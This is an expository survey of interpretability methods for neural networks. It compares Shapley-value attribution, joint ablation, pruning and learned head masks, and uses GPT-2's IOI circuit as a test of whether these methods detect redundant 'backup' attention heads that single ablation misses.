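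Averages by coalition size converge more slowly than the Shapley value. With 400 orderings, each head is restored at any given position fewer than three times on average. Grouping the 144 positions into ten bands gives each head about 40 credits per band, enough to see whether its contribution falls as other heads are restored. Two independent halves of the sample should also agree on the ranking and on the signs of the main interactions. Such agreement rules out large random errors, but not bias from the ablation baseline or from truncation, which both halves share.

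## Testing head scores by pruning

Researchers often check a ranking of components by ablating the lowest-ranked ones and measuring how well the rest of the network performs. If it performs better than when pruned by other rankings, they take this as evidence for the scores. The test is easy to run and requires no prior knowledge of the network. But when two components are substitutes, keeping one is enough to preserve performance, so a good result doesn't show that the ranking identified both.

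### Keeping the top components or removing them

Suppose a network has four heads. Either A or B alone is enough to supply a score of 1, C adds 0.3, and D does nothing, so the intact network scores 1.3. The Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.3 for C and 0 for D.

| Ranking, from the top | Score with only the top two | Score without the top two |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (Shapley values) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
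| A, C, D, B (treats B as useless) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| C, then A, B and D tied (single-ablation effects) | 1.3 or 0.3 | 1.0 |

Only the Shapley ranking identifies both substitutes, but when the experimenter keeps two heads, it does worse than the ranking that treats B as useless, because it ranks B above C. The ranking by single-ablation effects may do just as well, depending on how the experimenter breaks the tie.

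Removing the top two heads favours the Shapley ranking, because the score falls furthest when both substitutes are gone. The two tests differ as faithfulness and completeness do for circuits with OR gates. But if the top group contains only two of three copies, the third hides the loss. A large loss also doesn't show which of the removed heads were substitutes, since removing a pair of heads that depend on each other would cause one too.

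### Shapley Head Pruning

*Shapley Head Pruning* by Held and Yang (2023), first released as a preprint in 2022, describes an early test of this kind on attention heads. They trained XLM-R Base, a multilingual language model with 144 heads, on English examples of two tasks and tested it in other languages. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another and labeling each word's part of speech. Held and Yang suspected that some heads serve particular languages and add noise in the rest.

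Held and Yang used accuracy on 512 examples in one language as the value function and zeros as the ablation baseline. They used Ghorbani and Zou's estimator, but stopped each ordering once fewer than half the heads remained and stopped sampling a head once the sign of its score was reasonably certain. They then removed every head with a clearly negative score, without retraining the model.

A negative Shapley value can reveal harm that single ablation misses. If either of two heads can spoil an answer on its own, removing one doesn't help, but both have negative Shapley values. But truncating halfway makes such pairs harder to find, because it halves their scores relative to those of heads with fixed effects.

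The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each method removed the same number of heads. The gradient ranking, which Paul Michel and colleagues proposed in 2019, scores a head by how sensitive the model's error is to that head.

| Task and languages | Shapley values | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, average of 15 languages | +1.6 | +0.4 | −3.5 |
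| Word labelling, Chinese | +12.4 | −1.3 | +5.1 |
| Word labelling, five other languages | +1.3 to +2.2 | −0.4 to 0 | −0.8 to +0.3 |

The largest gain was on Chinese word labelling, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2 to 62.6 percent. Removing 18 heads at random also raised accuracy, by about two fifths as much, although Held and Yang conclude that random pruning either doesn't help or does harm. The method's other gains were much smaller. In seven of the 13 languages tested on word labelling, no head had a clearly negative score, so the method removed none.

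The gradient ranking did worse partly because it doesn't distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones. Both can have large gradients, so removing the heads with the smallest gradients mostly removes heads that do little.

Held and Yang also removed heads one by one until none remained. Averaged over all stages of the inference task, their scores beat random removal by 5.8 points and the gradient ranking by 0.6. With 44 percent of the heads left, their lead over the gradient ranking was 12.2 points. The gradient ranking did better once more than 80 percent of the heads had been removed, but by then neither ranking left the model much above chance.

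Their shortened orderings also beat sampling complete orderings by 1.6 points on average, even though only complete orderings estimate the actual Shapley value. This may be because the shortened orderings measure heads only in networks with at least half their heads, where most useful pruning takes place. Sampling noise may also have contributed.

Held and Yang did not compare their scores with single-ablation effects. Removing one head at a time would also give a signed score and might have identified many of the same harmful heads, so the experiment doesn't show that the joint ablations were necessary. The joint ablations took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient ranking, so Held and Yang suggest using gradients to choose candidates and Shapley values to determine their signs. This would discard backups whose gradients are near zero in the intact network.

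### Neurons, experts and image filters

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to three other kinds of component. They call the method multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. The first network was a small handwritten-digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons. They trained it with and without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and ran the test in both directions.

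| Training | Without the top 40 neurons | With only the top 40 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| With a penalty on weights | Accuracy falls to chance | No loss |
| Without a penalty | Accuracy falls to 50 percent | Slight loss |

Without the penalty, 40 neurons are nearly enough to classify the digits, but the other 160 alone can classify half the digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent by chance. The two groups are therefore partly redundant. Detecting this requires both tests, but they don't show which neurons can replace which. With the penalty, the network relies almost entirely on the same few neurons for several digits.

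The second network was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which every layer has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router decides which of them process each token. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16 percent from 87.8 percent, while removing the other seven experts in that layer caused no significant drop.

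Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has redundant experts. The two results are also consistent with the other seven experts in the layer doing nothing for these tasks. Distinguishing the two cases would require removing all eight. If accuracy fell no further than it does when only the main expert is removed, the other seven contribute nothing, while a much larger drop would mean that they had partly compensated for the main expert's removal.

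Dixit and colleagues next used the arithmetic scores to prune the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The intact model answers about 65 percent of them correctly. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 percent, about as much as removing one high-ranked expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking separates important experts from unimportant ones on a harder task than the one used for scoring. They report no other ranking for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this result required Shapley values.

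The third network generates pictures of faces. Dixit and colleagues computed a Shapley value for each of its 1,987 filters at every pixel. Filters in the first layer affected whole facial features, and those in later layers affected edges and textures. These values show where a filter acts, but Dixit and colleagues did not use them to test whether one filter can substitute for another.

### A score that favours copies

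Bouchaffra's pairwise Shapley scores for TinyLlama, which come from attention patterns rather than ablations, were highest in layers 8 to 16. The pruning test was on GPT-2, so it provides no direct evidence about the TinyLlama scores.

A head's score is the entropy of its own attention pattern plus half the information it shares with each of the other heads in its layer. Two heads with identical patterns of entropy H therefore get H + H/2 = 1.5H each. Bouchaffra's general definition of dividends gives the shared term the opposite sign, so under it they would each get H − H/2 = 0.5H. The version used for pruning tends to keep heads that resemble many others and remove distinctive ones.

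Even so, removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, only from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20 percent at random raised it to about 38.0. When Bouchaffra removed 12 percent or fewer, random removal sometimes did better. Bouchaffra compared the scores only with random removal, which is a weak test because any score somewhat related to a head's usefulness should beat it.

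### Whether interactions are worth their cost

Pruning by individual head scores relies on the assumption that the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Measuring interactions avoids this assumption but takes more evaluations. Butler and colleagues used their method, ProxySPEX, to test whether accounting for interactions improves pruning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They considered 96 heads at a time for pruning, from the first three layers, three middle layers or the last three, and left all other layers intact.

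For each group, they measured accuracy on 120 American history questions with each of 5,000 random subsets of the heads left in place. They then fitted gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They extracted the strongest interactions from the trees and calculated which heads to keep. Collecting the data took about two and a half hours per group on one H100 processor.

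The main comparison was with LASSO, a linear regression that gives each head one score and sets many scores to zero. ProxySPEX kept accuracy higher than LASSO did in all three groups and at all three pruning levels. The individual gaps are uncertain because, with only 111 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points.

The trees can find an interaction among many heads more easily if smaller subsets of those heads also interact. Groups of heads that substitute for each other have this property, but a three-way XOR does not. Butler and colleagues confirmed that interactions among many words or image patches usually come with interactions among smaller subsets of them, but did not report the same check for heads.

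Butler and colleagues found that heads within a layer interact, and that the interaction is larger in deeper layers. Part of it may come from how they ablated heads. After zeroing some heads in a layer, they scaled up the remaining output to compensate. Suppose a layer has two heads that each add 1. With one head in place, scaling doubles its output to 2, which is also the total with both. The pair difference is then 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, so two independent heads look like perfect substitutes. The effect on any one pair is much smaller in a layer of 32 heads. They used the same scaling at every depth, so scaling alone doesn't explain why the interaction was larger in deeper layers.

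Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that one score per head is enough to find a few heads that a skill depends on. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are near zero. Bair and colleagues remove a random 1 to 5 percent of the heads in each evaluation, fit a LASSO to the results, and treat any interactions as noise. They then remove the five heads whose removal is predicted to do the most harm.

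They compared how well the two methods find the heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for mathematics. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the five heads each method chose.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Word problems | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
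| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

Compressed sensing did about as well as ProxySPEX with fewer evaluations and over ten times as many heads to search. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the 5,000 evaluations that Butler and colleagues used for each group. Its search was easier, though, because its three layers contained heads 15.13 and 16.21. Removing these two lowers accuracy on the word problems by about 35 points. Modelling interactions helps little when two heads account for most of the effect.

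The evaluation counts also exclude the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 evaluations with 1, 2 and 5 percent of the heads removed. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the 1,024 needed to remove each head once.

Compressed sensing is also poorly suited to finding substitutes, because when 2 percent of the heads are removed at random, any particular pair is missing together in only about one evaluation in 2,500. The comparison therefore shows that one score per head can find indispensable heads, but it provides little evidence about whether interactions help to find substitutes.

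Another experiment by Bair and colleagues suggests that interactions do matter. They chose five heads in two ways. In the first, they removed each head on its own and chose the five with the largest effects. In the second, they removed the most important head and remeasured all the others before each further choice. If the effects were additive, both methods would choose the same heads. The table gives the loss of performance after removing each set of five.

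| Task in Llama-3.1-8B | Measured once (1,024 evaluations) | Remeasured after each choice (5,120) | Compressed sensing (100 to 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics word problems | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Writing code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

Pruning with remeasured scores did more damage on every task. A likely reason is that some heads become important only after others are removed, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit. Noise could explain part of the difference, especially for swearing, where the search used only six prompts. Remeasuring doesn't estimate an interaction index, but it does score heads in some of the states where backups have a measurable effect. It would still miss a group of heads if removing each one alone had no effect at the start.

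The two studies also test different things. Butler and colleagues try to remove many heads while preserving as much performance as possible, whereas Bair and colleagues try to do as much damage as possible by removing five. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept their chosen heads and removed most of the others. The model performed poorly, so the chosen heads, though necessary for the task, were not sufficient.

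### Learned masks

A third approach also removes many components at once but assigns no credit for individual coalitions. It gives each component a gate and trains the gates by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It first trains the gates to improve the model's predictions, then trains them twice more from the resulting values, once with a small push towards 1 and once with a small push towards 0.

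A head is facilitating if its gate stays near 1 despite the push towards 0, and interfering if its gate stays near 0 despite the push towards 1. If the gate follows the push both times, the head is irrelevant. The training takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

For an OR pair, the push towards 0 can close one gate, after which the other has to stay open. The method then labels one substitute facilitating and the other irrelevant, which repeats the blind spot of the pruning test. Another training run may close the other gate, so Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

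| Task | Heads facilitating in all ten runs | Heads facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and can each do the task. If so, many different rankings could pass the same pruning test. Unstable training would also make the labels vary between runs, and the share of heads labelled facilitating at least once can only grow with more runs. Showing that two heads are substitutes would still require removing each one alone and then both together.

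In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of components instead of a single set. Each training step draws a random number k and sets the components' gates to sum to k, opening them wider for higher-scoring components. Activations from a corrupted prompt replace whatever the gates shut out. The training then adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. Because k varies, this produces one ranking that should work for sets of every size.

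Unlike the Shapley value, which averages over all coalitions of each size, Matryoshka Attribution evaluates only the sets that its current ranking favours. In the four-head example, the best ranking for every size starts with A or B, then C. Once those two heads are included, the other substitute adds nothing, so it could come last.

On the circuit benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top components at several sizes and measures how much of the gap in logit difference between the fully ablated and intact networks they restore. A score of 1 would mean restoring the whole gap on average, so 5.6 means that the kept components produce a much larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the intact model does. Leaving out components that reduce this difference can raise the score. Arora and colleagues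 acknowledge the problem and add a measure that counts only whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. On that measure, their method led or came close behind integrated gradients, a gradient-based method.

Arora and colleagues see the lack of Shapley-style axioms as an advantage because the user can choose the objective directly. The scores then have no meaning beyond their order. For whole heads and MLPs, the learned ranking was broadly similar to the one from patching one component at a time. Training on joint ablations therefore doesn't ensure that a method finds backups, especially when its objective doesn't reward keeping a second copy.

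## Finding the backup heads of a known circuit

The IOI circuit is a good test of whether joint ablation finds what single ablation misses, because Wang and colleagues documented eight backup heads in it. Two papers from 2026 run this test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare what noising and denoising measure for each head, then remove heads in pairs and groups. Gong and colleagues remove the three name movers, then look for heads whose removal has a larger effect than before. Both groups conclude that single ablation gives a misleading picture of the circuit, but seem to disagree about three of the eight backups.

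### Two effects for the same head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow their terms from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Here the cause is the prompt and the intermediate step is one head's activation. Each clean prompt has a corrupted partner with the same wording but three new names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", so no name repeats. The output score is still the logit difference between the two names in the clean prompt. For each head, they calculate:

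- natural indirect effect = (score of the clean run) − (score of the clean run with the head's corrupted activation)
- pure indirect effect = (score of the corrupted run with the head's clean activation) − (score of the corrupted run)
- interaction term = natural indirect effect − pure indirect effect

The natural effect is the result of noising, which is the single-ablation effect with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. The pure effect is the result of denoising. The interaction term is negative if the head contributes less when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt, and positive if it contributes more. The values in the table are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

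| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Natural effect (single ablation) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | +0.378 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
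| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but removing it from the intact network lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Head 9.6 has the second-largest pure effect, yet removing it raises the logit difference by 0.473, so single ablation makes one of the three main heads look harmful.

### Denoising a head is not a coalition of one

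Noising one head gives exactly the coalition that contains every other head. One might expect denoising to give the coalition that contains only that head, but the two differ in three ways:

- **The head's own activation.** Denoising inserts an activation from the clean run, where all the earlier heads were working. In a coalition of one, the head has to compute its output from whatever the ablated network supplies.
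- **The other heads.** In a denoising run, they process the corrupted prompt and can react to the inserted activation. In a coalition of one, they stay fixed at their baselines.
- **The prompt.** A denoising run reads the corrupted prompt. A coalition of heads reads the original one, so the embeddings still carry the original names.

The first difference matters most for name movers. In the clean run, the S-inhibition heads have turned head 9.9's attention away from "John", so its activation carries mainly "Mary". Inserting that activation into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. When Aghilar and colleagues ablated all 26 heads in their larger experiment and then restored only 9.9, the logit difference fell by 0.525. They used means as the baseline, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the baseline alone is unlikely to explain the change of sign. A head can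 therefore have a large denoising effect and still fail to raise the logit difference when it is restored first in a Shapley ordering.

### Where the two rankings put the backups

Four of the eight backups (10.10, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.0) behave much like name movers. Denoising ranks them 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th of the 144 heads, while single ablation ranks them 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th. Vaidyanathan and colleagues present this as evidence that single ablation systematically ranks backups too low.

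Although these four heads rank from 15th to 128th, keeping the top 26 heads, the size of the documented circuit, would still retain three of them. It would drop only 9.0, which had a denoising effect of just 0.076. The fall of the main head 9.6 from 2nd to 142nd is a more serious mistake.

Denoising fails differently, placing only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, whereas single ablation includes all nine. These heads help steer the name movers' attention, but when the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", steering attention between its names can do little to favour one of those two over the other.

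The difference between the rankings depends on the corrupted prompt. The rank correlation between the natural and pure effects falls from 0.919 with a prompt that swaps the two names to 0.509 with three new names, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The swapped prompt isn't a better choice despite the higher agreement, because it still contains a repeated name, so ablating the heads that detect repetition probably has less effect. With this prompt, all four induction heads rank outside the top 26 under single ablation, including head 5.5, which ranks 2nd when the corrupted prompt has three new names.

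The same pattern appears across tasks. The correlation is 0.996 for choosing between singular and plural verbs, where the corrupted prompt changes one word, and 0.513 for completing a year range. Agreement between noising and denoising doesn't show that a network lacks redundancy, because the prompts may differ too little to reveal it.

### Removing 26 heads does more damage than removing 144

Replacing the activations of all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only those of the circuit's 26 heads lowers it by 4.75. The circuit-only drop is larger in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result is not due to a few unusual sentences.

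This happens because the other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name once it is removed. Removing these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second.

If we treat the circuit and the remaining heads as two players, the Shapley value of the remaining heads is the average of +1.44 and −1.08, or about 0.18. Judged by this average alone, the remaining heads seem hardly to matter, even though they have a substantial effect in both states. An experimenter who saved the separate contributions would see this effect.

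### Removing the name movers first

The interaction term describes a head's relationship with everything around it, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure cross-interactions to find out which heads are involved. The cross-interaction of a head with a group is the change in the head's single-ablation effect once the group is removed. For a useful head, a positive change suggests that the group can do some of the same work. The interaction term has the opposite sign for substitutes.

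| Backup | What it does | Effect with the name movers intact | Effect after their removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Acts like a name mover | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Acts like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.1 | Acts like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Acts like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
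| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to "John" and lowers its logit | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Favours "John" | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |

Removing the name movers hardly changes three of the four heads that act like them. The largest changes are in head 11.2, which switches from harming the answer to supporting it, and head 10.2, whose effect grows sixfold.

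The interaction term would not have predicted these responses. Head 10.10 has a clearly negative term (−0.368) but no response, while head 11.2 has a term of almost zero (+0.002) and the strongest response. A negative term therefore shows that something in the clean run reduces a head's contribution, but not that the name movers are responsible.

A head that doesn't respond may still be redundant, just as a pair test can miss redundancy among three perfect substitutes. Removing the name movers leaves seven other documented backups in place, and some of them may compensate for 10.10 or 10.1. Testing this requires removing those backups too.

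The head that changes most when the name movers are missing is outside the backup group. The effect of negative name mover 10.7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a change of about 1.5, which exceeds the sum of the changes in all eight backups. A search only for heads that take over the name movers' work will miss this head, although losing its negative effect also keeps the logit difference high.

A positive cross-interaction can also mean that a harmful head depends on another head. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. This change is positive, but the two heads are not substitutes. All 36 cross-interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that feed them are negative, as expected for heads that work in sequence.

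Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used the method on the circuit for completing year ranges, where earlier researchers had described the first MLP layers mostly as a chain. Removing MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that the two layers partly replace each other. The excess was 0.194 when the replacement activations came from individual corrupted prompts instead of an average. Joint ablation can therefore reveal undocumented overlap, and in this case testing a pair was enough.

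### How conditional co-ablation scores a head

Gong and colleagues make the question more specific: given a known set of main heads, which others become more important after the main heads are gone? Their method, conditional co-ablation, has four steps:

1. Run the intact network and record the logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Remove all the main heads together and record the new logits.
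4. With the main heads still missing, remove each candidate and record how the logits change from step 3.

The score is the size of the change in step 4 minus the size of the change in step 2. With 3 name movers and 141 candidates, the procedure takes 284 evaluations, counting the intact run. On one GPU, scoring GPT-2 small on 48 prompts took less than six seconds.

To measure size, let cᵢ be the change in the logit of token i and pᵢ the token's probability in the intact network. Then

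size = Σ pᵢ × (cᵢ − c̄)², summed over the whole vocabulary,

where c̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting c̄ removes any shift shared by all logits, which would leave the predictions unchanged. The method then averages the sizes over prompts. It requires no right or wrong answer, so an experimenter can use it without defining a logit difference.

This measure is quadratic, like the KL divergence that made Jain and colleagues' pairs of sycophancy heads hard to interpret. But step 4 starts from the network without the main heads. If a candidate doesn't interact with them, it changes the logits by the same amount in both states, so its score is exactly 0.

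### Why the score includes every interaction with the removed set

Gong and colleagues use the example q + (1 − q)a to prove that measuring single heads in the intact network can miss a dormant backup. Conditional co-ablation gives the backup a positive score and a disconnected component a score of 0, because only the backup has an effect once the main component is removed.

A second result connects the method to OR terms. An OR term counts as long as any member of its group is in place, so removing a set of heads loses exactly those terms whose members all belong to the set. Removing candidate u from the intact network loses only the term for u by itself. Removing u after the main set S loses that term and every term that joins u to heads in S. The difference is therefore

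(effect of u after removing S) − (effect of u in the intact network) = Σ o(R ∪ {u}), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S.

For three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three groups of three and one group of four. The method measures their total without calculating each one. For the logit difference, this total is the same cross-interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure.

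The terms can cancel, and the total depends on which heads are in S. If A, B and C are perfect substitutes, the total for C is 0 when S contains only A and 1 when S contains both A and B. An experimenter who includes only some of the main heads in S could therefore miss a backup.

The score also differs from the total because it compares squared effects. If we measured only the logit difference, head 11.2 would have a squared effect of about 0.13 before we removed the name movers and 0.06 afterwards. Its score would be negative, even though it responds more than any other backup. The method detects effects that grow in size, but a head that changes from harmful to helpful may have a smaller effect afterwards.

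### Recovering the eight backups

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the main set and tested how well the scores separate the eight documented backups from the other 133 heads. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so the table also includes results for candidates from those layers only.

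| Score | AUC, all candidates | AUC, last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| AtP* (gradient estimate in the intact network) | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 | – |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to "Mary" | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Change in direct effect after removing the name movers | 0.971 | 0.887 |
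| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.909 |

The subtraction accounts for much of the method's success, because without it, heads that were important all along also rank highly. Using the difference between AtP* scores in the two states gives an AUC of 0.938, so gradients can replace most of the ablations in a model where 284 evaluations would take too much compute.

AtP* was the strongest of the standard attribution scores in the intact network, but similarity of activity and attention to "Mary" (the fourth and fifth rows) also find the backups using information from that network. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only measurements of one head at a time. Similarity of activity also uses the identity of the name movers, and attention to "Mary" uses knowledge of the task. Both scores lose most of their advantage when the candidates come only from the last three layers. Conditional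 co-ablation loses little of its advantage, which is better evidence for the method than its overall AUC.

Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking has errors near the top. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are documented backups, and two documented backups are usually outside the top 20. Some of the apparent errors may be undocumented backups. Gong and colleagues built a separate reference set from attention patterns and direct effects in the intact network. This set contained three documented backups and two other heads, 11.1 and 11.6. The method recovered it with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

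### Does it matter which heads are removed?

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would disturb the network enough to expose the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and size of the change in the output. With each of these as the main set, the AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Using the S-inhibition heads instead gave 0.688. So the high AUC depends on removing the name movers, and removing equally damaging heads is not enough.

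The main set doesn't need to be complete in this circuit. Using only one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, and two gave 0.97, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74. Layer normalisation does not explain the result. When Gong and colleagues fixed its scaling at the values from the intact network, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth.

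Conditional co-ablation still requires identifying the main heads first, and single ablation would be a poor way to do it. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results, single ablation ranks the three name movers 12th, 142nd and 10th, whereas denoising ranks them 1st, 2nd and 3rd. For a new circuit, it would be reasonable to choose the main heads by denoising and then run conditional co-ablation. Neither paper tests this combination, and the cutoff for main heads would need some care because three of the backups come next in the denoising ranking.

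### Freezing and completing the circuit

A head can become more important after the name movers are removed without repairing the damage. To check whether the eight heads selected by each method do repair it, Gong and colleagues repeated the freezing test they had used on the documented backups. The test removes the name movers while holding the selected heads' outputs at their values from the intact model.

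They also tested whether the selected heads complete the circuit. They measured how much the logit difference falls when the name movers are missing, both in the full network and in a circuit with all other heads mean-ablated. The gap between the two drops is the circuit's incompleteness, which was 0.47 for the circuit without backups.

| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Loss from freezing them | Incompleteness after adding them |
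|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' labels | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Effect after removal, without the subtraction | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Similarity of activity | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| AtP* | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Random choice | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The heads that conditional co-ablation selects account for some of the repair, and adding them to the circuit halves its incompleteness. But neither test reliably shows whether a method has found the documented backups. AtP* selects none of them and still does well on the freezing test. The score without the subtraction selects only one, yet it produces the most complete circuit.

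Part of the explanation may be that repair also comes from heads such as 10.7. A ranking by change in direct effect repeatedly selects 10.7, and freezing its top eight heads lowers the logit difference by 1.62. Gong and colleagues say this overshoots the result of freezing the documented backups. But selecting 10.7 is correct if the aim is to find everything that keeps the logit difference high.

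Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with each selected set and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 per prompt for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random sets, and 1.71 for the score without the subtraction. Removing the name movers and documented backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 on average, so it is hard to agree with Gong and colleagues that 0.99 is a close match. Conditional co-ablation came closer on the predictions over the whole vocabulary, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random sets.

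### Weaker results outside the IOI backups

No other circuit has backup labels of this kind, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure how much each head contributes to repair. They tested four main sets (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads) with three kinds of prompt each. The rank correlation between their scores and the measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, with set averages ranging from 0.030 for duplicate-token heads to 0.204 for name movers.

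The test limits how high these correlations can be. Removing the name movers, which are in layers 9 and 10, can't change the output of any head in layers 0 to 9. Freezing those heads has no effect, so 118 of the 141 candidates tie at zero repair. With so many ties, even a perfect ranking of the remaining heads would give a correlation of at most about 0.64. The observed 0.204 is well below that.

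They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model, by a factor of 6.7 on average across model families. The average factor for AtP* was 6.9, and the heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than those chosen by conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. A method can score well on this test by choosing any heads that matter for the task, dormant or not, so the results provide little evidence that conditional co-ablation finds backups in larger models.

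### Three heads that don't seem to be backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues find almost no cross-interaction between the name movers and heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, all of which Gong and colleagues count as backups. The results conflict less than this suggests, because the AUC is an average over eight heads and doesn't require all of them to respond. On average, five of the eight were in Gong and colleagues' top 15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also find five backups with a cross-interaction above 0.02. These could be the same five heads, but the counts alone don't establish that.

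Wang and colleagues' 2 percent cutoff for labeling backup heads applied to a head's direct effect after the name movers were removed, and did not require that effect to have grown. Removing the name movers can't change the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because two of the name movers are in the same layer, where heads work in parallel, and the third is in the next layer. The effects of 9.0 and 9.7 on the logits can change only if something later in the network changes. These heads are at best passive duplicates, so their small cross-interactions (+0.009 and +0.028) are expected.

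This explanation doesn't work for 10.10 and 10.1, which receive the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9. These two heads may write more strongly in favour of "Mary" after the name movers are gone, while later heads compensate when 10.10 or 10.1 is removed. The direct effects of 10.10 and 10.1 would then grow without their total effects growing.

**Output score.** Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure only the logit difference, whereas conditional co-ablation uses changes across the whole vocabulary. By Gong and colleagues' measure, less than 1 percent of each backup's effect is in the direction that separates the two names. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally has no effect on the logit difference but can have a large effect on the predictions. The two papers could therefore both be right about head 10.10.

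Gong and colleagues used zeros as the baseline for replacing activations, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a matched prompt with three new names. Zeros also remove whatever a head does on every prompt, so they could cause a response that the matched prompt doesn't. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with means, random draws and Gaussian noise, and the AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974, so the zeros probably don't explain the overall result. However, their random draws came from other IOI sentences at arbitrary token positions, which is quite different from using a matched prompt without a repeated name.

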